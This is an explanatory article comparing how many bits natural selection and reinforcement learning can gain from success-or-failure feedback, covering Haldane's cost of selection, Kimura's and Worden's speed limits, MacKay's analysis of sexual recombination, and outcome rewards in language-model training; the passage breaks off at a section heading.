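# How many bits natural selection and reinforcement learning can learn: limits on the rate of adaptation

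## Two kinds of learning from success and failure, and how to count their bits

Natural selection and reinforcement learning both improve a system through trial and feedback. Organisms vary, and some leave more offspring than others. A language model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader marks each one right or wrong. In both cases, the feedback shows which organisms or attempts succeeded, but not what they did well. How fast can a population or a model learn from this feedback alone?

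Information theory measures learning in bits. One bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so one bit settles a choice between two options and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. The best-known estimates are about one bit per generation for natural selection and at most one bit per attempt for reinforcement learning. Other estimates are many times larger, partly because different authors count different things.

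People compare the two processes because evolution produced human intelligence, and some writers on AI draw lessons from that history about what training will produce, assuming that selection and training learn in much the same way. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to one such lesson, the prediction that AI abilities will at some point jump ahead of the methods that keep AI safe, as human abilities jumped ahead of what evolution had shaped. He objects partly because the two processes differ in speed. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while selection gets one round.

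### Selection in a population

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a text written in a four-letter alphabet. The human genome is about three billion letters long. Members of a species differ at many places in this text, and each alternative at one of these places is called a gene variant, or allele. New variants come from copying errors, called mutations. A generation is one round of reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes fitness in terms of differences in organisms' capacities to survive and reproduce in their environment. In the mathematics, fitness is the expected number of offspring relative to the population's average.

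*Selection As Noisy Channel*, an online tutorial on classical population genetics, reduces selection to multiplying each type's share of the population by its fitness, then rescaling the shares so that they add up to one. Suppose half a population carries variant A, with fitness 1.05, and the other half carries variant a, with fitness 1. Average fitness is 1.025, so A's expected share in the next generation is 0.5 × 1.05 / 1.025, or 51.2%. This rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem for updating beliefs, with fitness in place of the likelihood of the evidence.

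The 51.2% is an expected value. Real populations are finite and some well-adapted animals die by accident, so variant frequencies also move by chance, which is called random drift. In a population of 100 with equally common variants, the tutorial's formula gives drift a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, roughly four times the increase that selection gave A. Selection can still make A more common over many generations, because its small effect is consistently in one direction while drift changes direction at random.

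Without new mutations, one variant eventually spreads to every member of the population and the rest disappear. Biologists call this a substitution when the variant that spreads replaces an older one. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that in a population of N organisms with one copy of the gene each, a single new copy has a 1/N chance of taking over even if it makes no difference to fitness.

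The simple reweighting rule describes clones, which inherit a whole genome. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in a child, changes the calculation because it breaks up successful combinations of variants and assembles new ones.

### Reward in a language model

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The model gets feedback at every token, as a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty.

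In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, and it can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The standard arrangement is an outcome reward, a single number given for the whole episode once the output is complete, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training algorithm for small language models, uses this arrangement. The model's pass rate, p, is the probability that an episode succeeds.

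The usual way to learn from such rewards is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's probability distribution over outputs. For every token in an episode, the algorithm computes the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. It multiplies this change by the episode's reward, then sums the results over a batch of episodes to make one update. This makes rewarded outputs more likely, but it applies the same reward to every token in a successful episode, including tokens that were part of a detour.

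Many implementations first subtract the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward. If two of four attempts pass, the average is ½, so each pass counts as +½ and each failure as −½. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines on ways to fine-tune models with fewer resources, describes experiments that do this.

A model that makes a mistake in the last line of a proof and a model that misreads the question both get a reward of 0, so the reward alone cannot show where or why a mistake occurred. *STRIDE* (2026) makes this point formally, showing that the map from attempts to rewards is heavily many-to-one, and proposes step-by-step feedback in words as a remedy.

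### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities do nearly all the work in this subject.

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is the average number of bits an efficient code needs to report the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of 1 in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always "fail". A signal can have high entropy without being informative about anything in particular, as pure static does. Adami stresses the distinction between entropy and information for this reason in *What is information?*, an elementary introduction.

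The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a distribution ψ and a baseline φ, it is D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ), which is zero only when the two are identical. If chance alone would put each of the four DNA letters at a given position in a genome equally often, and selection makes it the same letter every time, the divergence is 2 bits. A weaker bias gives a smaller divergence, such as 0.53 bits for a variant with a 90% probability against a baseline of 50%.

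Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at Y minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a clerk records the result of a fair coin toss and gets it wrong one time in ten. The toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a reader of the record is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the record holds 0.53 bits of information about the toss. This matches the previous figure because the mutual information between X and Y is the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y when X is known and its distribution when X is not (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*).

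### Three counts for the same event

Each of these quantities gives a different answer to "how many bits did it learn?"

**Feedback information** is the entropy of the signal received: who survived, or what reward each episode got. It leaves out the attempts themselves, even when a model generates thousands of tokens. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that without the reward, the sampled text contains no useful signal for improving at the task. They therefore count only k·H(R) bits for k attempts at one problem, where H(R) is the entropy of a single reward.

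**Distribution shift** is the KL divergence between the distribution with selection or training and the distribution without it. Hledík and colleagues define information in evolution this way, using what mutation and drift alone would have produced as the baseline. The measure therefore reflects how differently the same sequence could have evolved under identical conditions. The measure can fall as well as rise. In their simulations of a strongly favoured variant, the shift in the population's makeup grows quickly while the variant spreads, but part of the gain is lost by the time the variant has taken over or died out.

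**Retained information** is the information about the objective that remains in the genome or the weights after redundancy, noise and loss. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) illustrates this with Alice, a geneticist in prison who can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. She picks a rule for choosing which flies breed, applies it for many generations, and releases the last generation. Bob catches one fly outside, sequences its genome and tries to work out the rule. The mutual information between the rule and that genome is the amount of information selection has stored.

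Watkins restricts Bob to a single fly because each member of a species has to carry the instructions for building one. With a large sample, Alice could encode her message in the proportions of different flies, and no single fly would hold more than a small part of it. The set-up also avoids the problem that drift looks just like random selection. Changes that don't depend on Alice's rule give Bob no information about it, so they add no bits to the count.

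The three counts differ in a small example. Two of four offspring carry variant A and two carry variant a. The environment is equally likely to favour either variant, and the two carriers of the favoured one survive to breed.

- An onlooker who cannot read the genes faces six equally likely pairs of survivors. Learning which pair lived is worth log₂ 6, so the feedback information is 2.58 bits.
- Suppose A was the favoured variant. A randomly chosen parent would have carried A half the time without selection and now carries it for certain. The distribution shift is 1 bit.
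- The survivors breed, and copying errors flip the variant in one child in ten. Someone who catches a single child and reads its gene can name the favoured variant with 90% reliability. The retained information is 0.53 bits.

Of the 2.58 bits, 1.58 merely record which offspring happened to carry the winning variant. Mutation destroyed another 0.47.

Even with one way of counting, the number of bits depends on what is measured. If two survivors were picked at random from the four, both would carry A one time in six. The distribution shift is therefore 2.58 bits for the pair of parents, compared with 1 bit for one parent. Hledík and colleagues prove that, in general, the shift in the state of the whole population is at least as large as the shift in a genome drawn from it, which is at least as large as the shift in any trait that the genome produces.

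### A ceiling, and what it leaves open

A theorem called the data-processing inequality connects the first count to the last. If the objective can influence the learner only through the feedback, the learner cannot have more information about the objective than the feedback carried, which cannot exceed the feedback's entropy. In the four-offspring case, these three quantities are 0.53, 1 and 2.58 bits. The middle figure is how much someone could learn about the environment from the survivors if they could also read their genes. A better algorithm can only capture more of the information that the feedback already carries.

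The ceiling applies to what new feedback adds. A pretrained model already holds information about arithmetic before anyone rewards it for a correct sum, and a genome carries the results of earlier selection. The ceiling also assumes that this feedback is the only source of new information. In the framework of Lu and colleagues, the reward may be only one part of what an agent observes. If a model reads error messages during an episode and the training algorithm learns from them, those messages carry bits too.

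Distribution shift has no such limit. Suppose a model passes one in eight attempts at some type of problem before training and every attempt afterwards. Its output distribution has shifted by at least 3 bits on each problem, or at least 3,000 bits over a thousand separate problems. But a single bit of feedback could have been enough if the model already had two complete strategies and only had to settle on one. A large change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the model received much information from feedback.

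Even a learner that receives information at the maximum rate may not fill its memory or keep everything relevant. The human genome could hold at most about 6 billion bits, at two per letter, but Hledík and colleagues think it likely holds far less because much of the sequence is to some degree random. Lu and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning agent with limited memory generally cannot keep everything relevant that its experience reveals, so it must prioritize what to keep.

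Expressing any of these counts as a rate requires choosing a unit, and the choice can change the figure by many orders of magnitude. The 2.58 bits per generation above come to 0.65 bits per offspring. For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines gives figures for a well-known run, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The run took 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, which makes 5.3 million episodes. If each episode yields at most one bit, the ceiling is 16 bits per question, 512 bits per update and 5.3 million bits for the run. With episodes of 10,000 tokens, the ceiling per token is a ten-thousandth of a bit.

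Pretraining appears to provide far more information on that last scale, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits. But bits counted in the same units can still carry different kinds of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the per-token arithmetic but argues that most of what pretraining learns concerns the wording of text in general and has little to do with success at any given task, while the reward concerns only that success.

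## The case that selection gains about one bit per generation

If a species' numbers hold steady, each couple leaves two surviving offspring on average. A couple with 16 young loses 14 of them, and selection can at most determine which 14. In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this 3 bits of selection pressure, because it takes three halvings to get from 16 to 2. Yudkowsky puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, which is one halving, from four young to two. Many mammals have more than four young, but selection never keeps exactly the fittest ones. That one bit is the total for all the gene variants under selection in the species.

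The argument that a limit on deaths is also a limit on bits starts from a calculation in "The Cost of Natural Selection", which the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1957. The paper is reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990).

### How many deaths one substitution takes

Haldane's example was the peppered moth. Pale moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees until industrial smoke killed the lichens and blackened the trunks. Birds then ate more of the pale moths, and a dark variant spread. Selection was so strong that, in field studies, the share of the more conspicuous form could halve in a single day. Haldane wrote that if ten other inherited traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. It could, however, have survived ten such episodes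 if they had happened in different centuries.

The cost of a single episode is easiest to work out for organisms that carry one copy of each gene and reproduce as clones. Let p be the new variant's share of the population in some generation, and q = 1 − p the old variant's share. Selection kills a fraction k of the old variant's carriers and none of the new variant's. The selective deaths in that generation are then a fraction d = kq of the whole population. The new variant's carriers all survive while the population shrinks to 1 − d of its former size, so their share becomes

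p′ = p / (1 − d).

If selection kills 10% of the population, for instance, the new variant's share grows by a factor of 1/0.9. Over the whole substitution the share has to grow from its starting value, p₀, to 1, so all these factors must multiply to 1/p₀. In logarithms:

Σ −ln(1 − d) = −ln p₀.

When d is small, −ln(1 − d) is almost equal to d. The total of selective deaths, as a multiple of the population size, is therefore

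D = Σ d ≈ −ln p₀.

Haldane gets the same result by integration. The result does not depend on k, the strength of selection, because a variant with half the advantage causes half as many deaths per generation but takes twice as many generations to spread.

The variant's starting share affects the number of deaths only through its logarithm. For a variant that starts in one organism in 100, the deaths total 4.6 times the population size. The figure rises to 9.2 times for one in 10,000 and 13.8 times for one in a million.

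The approximation fails when selection is very strong. If the old variant suddenly becomes lethal, the substitution takes one generation and D is only about 1. But if the new variant starts at a share of one in 10,000, the population loses 9,999 of every 10,000 organisms at once.

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, which usually raises D. While a variant is rare, nearly all its carriers have just one copy. Haldane assumed that a newly useful variant had previously been harmful and that mutation had kept it at a low frequency, about one copy in 20,000. If a single copy gives the full benefit, D is 9.9, as it would be for clones. If it gives half the benefit, D is twice as large. If it gives only a tenth, D is about 79, because many animals then die without making the variant much more common. A fully recessive variant, which has no effect unless an animal has two copies, would start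 at a higher frequency, perhaps one in 100, but D would still be about 105. Haldane concluded that D usually lies between 10 and 100 and took 30 as a representative value.

### One substitution in 300 generations

If each substitution requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population size, a species that completes one every n generations loses about 30/n of its population to selection in each generation. When this fraction is large, deaths from different genes overlap, and the species' fitness is better expressed as e^(−30/n) of what it would be if every animal had the best genes. One substitution every 7.5 generations would reduce fitness to 2% of that optimum, which Haldane thought hardly compatible with survival. Fitness would be half the optimum with one substitution every 43 generations, and about 90% with one every 300.

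The figure of 300 generations is Haldane's judgement of what is probable, not a measurement. He regarded one substitution in 43 generations as intense selection, comparable to that on the peppered moth, and doubted that selection had often been that intense.

Haldane checked his estimate against the fossil record. If two closely related species differ at 1,000 genes, and each substitution takes 300 generations, the split needs at least 300,000 generations. The palaeontologist Frederick Zeuner had estimated that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve. Haldane found the agreement satisfactory, but the test is weak because the number of gene differences was also a guess. He admitted that nobody knew the number and thought it might be several thousand.

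Some indirect evidence suggested that the number is large. The geneticist Reginald Punnett had measured the viability of 18 sweet pea mutants. Mutants from the eighteenth or early nineteenth century were about as viable as normal plants, while those that had appeared between 1901 and 1912 had viabilities between 0.82 and 0.96 of normal. Haldane inferred that breeders had unknowingly selected many other genes that made the older mutants healthier. Such hidden adjustment takes many deaths, because replacing a gene requires just as many when the result is barely visible as when it is obvious.

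The limit applies to ordinary conditions. The first land vertebrates, or the first colonists of an island, may have had few competitors or predators. Haldane thought that a species in that position could survive with a tenth of the reproductive capacity of its adapted descendants, and so could evolve very fast for a while.

In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, the geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow report an objection by the mathematician William Feller. He pointed out that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because Haldane neglected changes in population size. A poorly adapted population may shrink, which leaves fewer animals to die. But this affects the number of deaths more than the argument about bits, which depends on the fraction of the population that dies in each generation.

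Haldane did not present the numbers as settled, and ended the paper by expecting that the conclusions "will probably need drastic revision".

### From deaths to bits

Kimura derived a rate of learning from Haldane's cost of selection in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) and, at greater length, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Kimura defined the information in a genetic change as the negative logarithm of the probability that the change would have happened by chance.

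Without selection, every copy of a gene has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later copies, so a variant with a starting share of p₀ takes over with probability p₀. If selection makes the takeover certain, the substitution is worth log₂(1/p₀) bits, or 10 bits for a variant that starts at one in 1,024. This is a distribution shift, measured on the variant that the population ends up with.

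Haldane's sum over generations already contains this quantity. Dividing it by ln 2 to change the base of the logarithm gives

Σ −log₂(1 − d) = log₂(1/p₀).

So a generation in which a fraction 1 − d of the population survives selection contributes −log₂(1 − d) bits. That is 1 bit if half survive, 2 bits if a quarter survive, and 0.15 bits if 90% survive.

Kimura expresses this through the substitutional load, Lₑ, the loss of fitness that ongoing substitutions cause, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rate of information gain is then

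H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation.

If a population doubles each generation and selection removes half of it, the load is ln 2 and the gain is 1 bit. The physicist David MacKay, who disputes the limit for sexual species, says Kimura put the maximum at 1 bit per generation under this doubling assumption. MacKay also reports that the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith estimated 1 bit.

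Kimura's estimate of the actual rate is lower, at 0.29 bits per generation. It comes from a load of 0.199, which Kimura derived from a hypothesis called the principle of minimum genetic load. Under this hypothesis, mutation rates and the degree of dominance evolve to minimize the total fitness a population loses to harmful mutations and to the deaths needed to replace old variants. Kimura's inputs were Haldane's rate of one substitution per 300 generations and a figure for the damage done by inbreeding. The calculation also predicted a mutation rate and a degree of dominance, and both agreed fairly well with observations of fruit flies.

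Kimura estimated a total gain on the order of 10⁸ bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which fits a rate of 0.29 bits per generation and about one generation a year. He compared this with an earlier estimate of 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits for the information content of the human organism.

The 0.29 figure looks too high by Kimura's own definition. At one substitution per 300 generations, it implies 86 bits per substitution, which would require a variant to start at about one copy in 10²⁶. No animal population is nearly that large. The discrepancy arises because the conversion from load to bits is exact only for clones, or for variants that give their full benefit in a single copy. In other cases, dominance increases the number of deaths without changing the starting share, so 1.44 Lₑ is an upper limit. With Haldane's typical starting share of one in 20,000, a substitution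 adds 14.3 bits, or about 0.05 bits per generation.

Counted another way, the genome appears to hold more than Kimura's total. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from the observation that selection acts against changes in at least 7% of human DNA. At two bits per letter, that 7% comes to about 390 million bits, or 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

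But Peck and Waxman show that a count of letters under selection can be very wrong when genes interact. They use the NK model, in which the effect of one letter on fitness can depend on other letters. In its extreme version, every letter affects the contribution of every other. A population that starts with a random genome of five million letters then makes only about 17 beneficial substitutions before any further single change would reduce fitness. By the letter count, the genome now holds 10 million bits, though nearly all of it is still the original random sequence. On Kimura's measure, 17 substitutions that each started from one copy in a million would amount to about 340 bits.

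Haldane's cost became an important argument for Kimura's neutral theory, according to which most DNA substitutions spread by drift and make little or no difference to fitness. These substitutions need no selective deaths and add no information. A review essay in Inference defends using Haldane's limit to calculate the largest number of changes that selection could have made, then attributing any observed changes beyond that number to other mechanisms.

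### One variant, three strengths of selection

In an example population of 100,000 clones with one copy of each gene, ten carry a useful variant, so its starting share is one in 10,000. By Haldane's formula, replacing the old variant takes about 920,000 deaths, which is ln 10,000 = 9.2 times the population size. By Kimura's definition, the substitution gains log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. The table follows the useful variant until the old one's share falls to one in 10,000. It sums the deaths generation by generation, so the total is somewhat lower when selection is stronger.

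| Share of old-variant carriers killed per generation | Generations | Selective deaths | Total bits | Average bits per generation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,833 | 917,000 | 13.3 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 175 | 879,000 | 13.3 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 27 | 689,000 | 13.3 | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ roughly tenfold in speed, but the number of deaths is nearly the same and the number of bits is identical. Even in the last row, selection gains an average of only half a bit per generation. For roughly the first half of the 27 generations, selection kills nearly half the population and gains almost a full bit each generation. In the second half, the new variant is already common, and removing the last carriers of the old one adds very little.

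### Information in visible traits

Haldane and Kimura deal with one gene at a time. In 1995, Robert Worden derived a limit that applies to the whole organism and covers sexual species. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates the result and defends it against MacKay.

Worden counts what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, or GIP. The phenotype is everything observable about an organism, from its cells to its behaviour. GIP measures how narrowly a trait is distributed in a species, compared with some other population. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while another species has only blue eyes, the second has one more bit of GIP. A species with weights of 50 ± 5 kg also has one more bit than a species with weights of 50 ± 10 kg, because halving the spread halves the range of possibilities.

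GIP excludes differences in DNA that have no observable effect. This avoids treating the random parts of a genome as knowledge, but it makes GIP purely relative. Biologists can always find another trait to measure, so GIP can't be totaled for a species. It can only measure a change between generations or a difference between populations.

The bound follows from the number of offspring. If a mating pair has N offspring on average and two survive to breed, selection can multiply the share of the best type by at most N/2 in a generation. GIP can therefore grow, in the long run, by no more than about

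log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

This is the same limit as before, with a surviving fraction of 2/N for N offspring per pair. Four offspring per pair allow at most 1 bit per generation, and 16 allow at most 3. Selection reaches this limit only if every death depends on the traits in question. Harmful mutations and the wait for useful ones slow the gain further.

Worden's 1995 abstract put the total at "typically a few bits per generation", and the 2022 paper puts it at the order of one bit. Both figures are for the whole phenotype. Because the immune system, the limbs and the brain share the total, Worden concludes that any one part typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

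Much of the 1995 paper argues that sexual reproduction does not change this. An example from the 2022 paper illustrates Worden's reasoning. A fish evolves a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design information and increases its number of offspring by 20%. The chance of getting 40 bits right at random is about one in 10¹², so the organ has to evolve in steps. Suppose there are ten steps of 4 bits, each adding 2% to fitness. One fish in 16 has the right traits for the first step by chance. With a 2% advantage, that group needs about 130 generations to grow to half the population, and then the second step can start. All ten steps take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

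Worden grants that recombination might help the right combination of traits appear. But he sees no way for it to speed up the spread of a combination that already exists, and in the example the spread takes up all the time.

The weak point in Worden's example is the assumption that the second step waits until the first is half complete, which makes sense if each step builds on the one before. If the ten improvements were independent, they could all spread at once in a sexual population, and recombination would bring them together in the same fish. All ten would then take about 130 generations, at 0.3 bits per generation. That rate is still below one bit, but it is ten times faster than when the steps wait, and the gain comes from the spread itself. Worden says that the 1995 mathematics is not rigorous and that others might find holes in the newer example.

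He allows one short-term exception. Moles have little use for eyes. If a single gene had switched off the development of their eyes but left the instructions intact, a descendant that returned to the surface could regain them within a few generations. Its GIP would rise far faster than the limit allows, because the information was already in the genome.

### Gene frequencies without chance

These derivations all assume a population so large that the frequency of each variant follows the formula exactly. In the worked example, the ten carriers with a 1% advantage always take over. In a real population of 100,000, the usual approximation for random drift gives them only about an 18% chance, because all ten lines usually die out early through bad luck.

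Worden considered finite populations and expected them to make little difference. Hledík and colleagues disagree. They class the setting as deterministic and attribute the strictness of Kimura's and Worden's limits to that, because making an outcome certain takes far more selection per bit than improving its odds.

The assumption also leaves out most of the feedback. Suppose the 100,000 organisms have 200,000 young and half of them survive. If every set of survivors is equally likely to an onlooker who cannot read their genes, a list of who survived contains nearly 200,000 bits. A deterministic model of one gene reduces this list to a single number, the variant's new frequency. One bit per generation therefore limits only how far selection can shift the probability that a randomly chosen parent carries the variant when it kills half the young. All the births and deaths together contain far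 more information, which leaves room for a population to learn about many genes at once.

### When one death removes many bad variants

Haldane doubted that selecting several genes together would reduce the number of deaths required. Suppose three newly useful variants each occur in one cell in 10,000. A population of 10¹² bacteria might then include one that carries all three, and its descendants can take over in a single sweep. But because they start as one cell in 10¹², the sweep requires deaths equal to 27.6 times the population size, exactly three times the 9.2 for a single variant. The combined sweep may take less time than three separate sweeps, but it requires as many deaths.

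This is correct for clones. In the late 1960s several geneticists, including Maynard Smith and John Sved, gave a counterargument for sexual populations. Haldane assumed that each gene causes deaths independently of the others, so the surviving fractions multiply, as they did for the moths with ten extra traits. Under truncation selection, animals instead compete for a limited number of places and those with the worst combinations of genes lose, so a single death can remove many inferior variants.

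Suppose a population has 1,000 genes that each come in a good and a bad variant. The two variants are equally common and mixed at random, and every animal has one copy of each gene. The average animal has 500 bad variants, with a standard deviation of about 16. The 10% of animals with the most bad variants have about 528 on average, so if they die, each death removes about 28 more bad variants than a random death would.

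The effect on each gene is the same as if carriers of the bad variant were 1.2% less likely to survive. If 1,000 separate dangers each imposed that disadvantage, each would kill about 0.6% of the population, and only 0.2% would survive them all. Truncation changes gene frequencies by the same amount while letting 90% of the population survive.

Part of the difference arises because Haldane measured the loss of fitness against an animal with the best variant of every gene. With 1,000 genes, each with two equally common variants, the chance that a given animal has the best variant of them all is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No such animal has ever lived, so real animals do not have to compete with it.

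The effect on the bit count is just as large. By Kimura's conversion, killing 10% of the population should yield at most 0.15 bits, but the 1,000 good variants together gain about 9 bits in one generation. Each variant increases its share by about 0.6%, a gain of 0.009 bits on Kimura's measure.

How far this reply applies to nature depends partly on why animals die. If birds kill the conspicuous moths and a disease kills the susceptible ones, whatever their other qualities, the deaths are closer to Haldane's separate dangers. If food or territory runs out and the weakest go without, the deaths are closer to truncation. Haldane distinguished crowded habitats, where competition and disease keep numbers down and a moderate loss of fertility hardly matters, from the margins of a species' range, where the species needs all its reproductive capacity to survive.

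The reply also assumes that the effects of genes add up to a score, an assumption that Worden's 2022 paper rejects as unrealistic. The 9 bits depend on the variants being well mixed. Among clones, truncation keeps whole genomes, and after some generations the survivors all descend from a few of the best. Their scores then hardly differ, so selection has little variation to act on until new mutations arise. Recombination can keep producing new combinations of the same variants, so the next generation again includes some animals with unusually many good variants and others with unusually few.

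## MacKay's case that sex raises the rate to the square root of genome size

In the chapter "Why have sex?" of *Information Theory, Inference and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay (2003) calculates how much recombination speeds up truncation selection. He compares two populations under the same selection, one with recombination and one with mutation alone. The population with mutation alone gains at most about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura's estimate. The population with recombination gains on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the number of genes.

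### The model

An organism in MacKay's model has one copy of each of G genes, and each gene is either good or bad. Fitness, F, is the number of good genes. MacKay's result depends on fitness being additive in this way. He also uses the normalized fitness f = F/G, the share of genes that are good, which is about ½ for a random genome and 1 for a perfect one.

In each generation, N organisms have 2N children in total. The parents then die, and the N fittest children become the next parents. The two versions of the model differ only in how children come to differ from their parents.

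Without sex, every organism has two children, which are copies of it except that each gene mutates with a small probability m, from good to bad or from bad to good. With sex, the N organisms form couples at random and each couple has four children. A child gets each gene from either parent with equal probability, independently of its other genes. The basic version of the sexual model has no mutations, so the population can only rearrange the variants it started with.

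If fitness follows a bell curve, the fitter half of the children average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean. Progress therefore depends on how widely the children's fitness varies and how much average fitness the population loses in producing that variation. Watkins uses the same 0.8 figure in a separate analysis of selective breeding.

### The rate without sex

Mutation does more harm than good once a genome is better than random, because it has more good genes to spoil than bad ones to repair. If an organism has 900 good genes out of 1,000 and ten random genes flip in its child, the child loses nine good genes on average and gains one. In general, mutation changes average fitness by

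mG(1 − f) − mGf = −2mG·δf,

where mG is the average number of mutations per child and δf = f − ½ is the excess of normalized fitness over one half.

Mutation also makes the children differ. The mutations of one generation add a variance of about mG to the children's fitness. The children inherit some variation from their parents as well, since selecting the better half of a bell curve leaves 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of its variance. In a steady state the children's variance V is the sum of both parts:

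V = mG + (1 − 2/π)V, so V = (π/2)mG.

The better half is then √(2/π) × √V = √(mG) above the average. The net gain in fitness per generation is

ΔF ≈ √(mG) − 2mG·δf.

The benefit grows with the square root of the number of mutations, but the harm grows in direct proportion to it. Four times as many mutations do four times the damage and give selection only twice as much to work with. The best compromise is mG = 1/(16δf²) mutations per child, which gives

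ΔF = 1/(8δf).

This formula does not depend on G, so at a given f, a population of clones with a million genes gains no more fitness per generation than one with a thousand. When three quarters of the genes are good, the best mutation rate is one per child, and fitness rises by half a unit per generation. When nearly all the genes are good, the best rate is one mutation in every four children, and fitness rises by a quarter of a unit per generation.

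The formula fails for a nearly random genome, where δf is close to zero. Mutations there barely reduce fitness on average, so clones can mutate heavily and make fast progress for a short time. But once 55% of the genes are good, the best possible gain has fallen to 2.5 units.

MacKay estimates that clones need about 2G generations to become perfect, the time it takes to gain the missing G/2 units at the final rate of a quarter of a unit per generation. The formula gives shorter times. It predicts G generations if the population could adjust its mutation rate to the best value at every stage, and 1.4G with a fixed rate of a quarter of a mutation per child. These shorter times are probably too optimistic, because the bell curve is a poor approximation when most children have no mutations. All three estimates are proportional to G.

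### The rate with sex

Suppose two parents each have the good variant of 500 of their 1,000 genes, scattered independently. At about 250 genes both parents have the good variant, and every child gets it. At another 250 both have the bad one. At the remaining 500 the parents differ, and the child's variant depends on a fair coin toss. The child's fitness is therefore 250 plus the number of heads in 500 tosses, which averages 500, the same as its parents, with a standard deviation of about 11.

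The average stays the same for fitter parents too. If both have 900 good genes, they share 810 of them and differ at 180, so the child averages 810 + 90 = 900. This child differs from either parent at about 90 genes. If 90 random mutations had caused those differences, they would have lowered the child's fitness by 72 units on average.

In general, parents differ at 2f(1 − f)G genes, and the coin tosses give their children a variance of ½f(1 − f)G. Differences between couples add more variance. A couple's average varies half as much as the fitness of single organisms does, and selection has already cut that variance to 36%. In a steady state,

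V = ½f(1 − f)G + ½(1 − 2/π)V, so V ≈ 0.61·f(1 − f)G.

The gain per generation is again 0.8 standard deviations:

ΔF ≈ 0.62·√(f(1 − f)G).

*Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, a review of the genetics of measurable traits, gives the standard rule breeders use for this calculation, which is that the response to selection equals the parents' advantage multiplied by the trait's heritability. Fitness is completely heritable in MacKay's model, so the children keep all of their parents' advantage. The review also describes the Bulmer effect, in which selection reduces the variance between families. Because of this effect, the variance above is only 61% of what it would be if every gene were independent of every other.

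The missing 39% comes from selection, which leaves good genes occurring together less often among the survivors than they would by chance. This happens because an organism with many good genes in one half of its genome can survive with fewer in the other half. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) proves that asexual reproduction creates and maintains such a pattern when fitness is additive and the population is infinite. Recombination at any point would therefore immediately increase the variation in fitness.

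Reproduction with two parents undoes only part of this pattern in each generation. Watkins analyses what he calls hypersexual reproduction, in which a child can draw every gene from a different member of the parent generation. This removes the pattern completely and raises the coefficient from 0.62 to 0.8, but the rate still scales with the square root of genome size.

### Where the square root comes from

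A hundred fair coin tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Ten thousand tosses give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With 100 times as many tosses, the spread is only ten times larger, because most of the heads and tails cancel out. A child's genome is like a set of such tosses, so the spread of fitness in a sexual population grows as √G, where G is the genome size.

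Selection moves the average by a fixed fraction of that spread, and recombination then produces a similar spread around the new average. Worden, who rejects the model's assumptions, explains the result in the same way and agrees that it follows from them. Since the whole climb is G/2 units long and each step is proportional to √G, the number of generations is also proportional to √G. The exact solution for a population that starts from random genomes is

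f(t) = ½[1 + sin(0.62t/√G)],

which reaches 1 after about 2.5√G generations.

This derivation assumes that all genes improve at the same rate and that the population is infinite. *Upper Bounds on the Runtime of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm* (Witt, 2017) confirms the scaling without these assumptions, for an algorithm that works like Watkins's hypersexual population. The algorithm generates a set of random strings of zeros and ones, keeps a fixed fraction with the most ones, and uses the frequency of ones at each position in the kept strings to generate the next set. Witt proves that the expected number of generations is at most of order √G, provided the population is large enough, and an earlier proof by Krejca and Witt shows that it can't be of a lower order.

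### Counting the gain in bits

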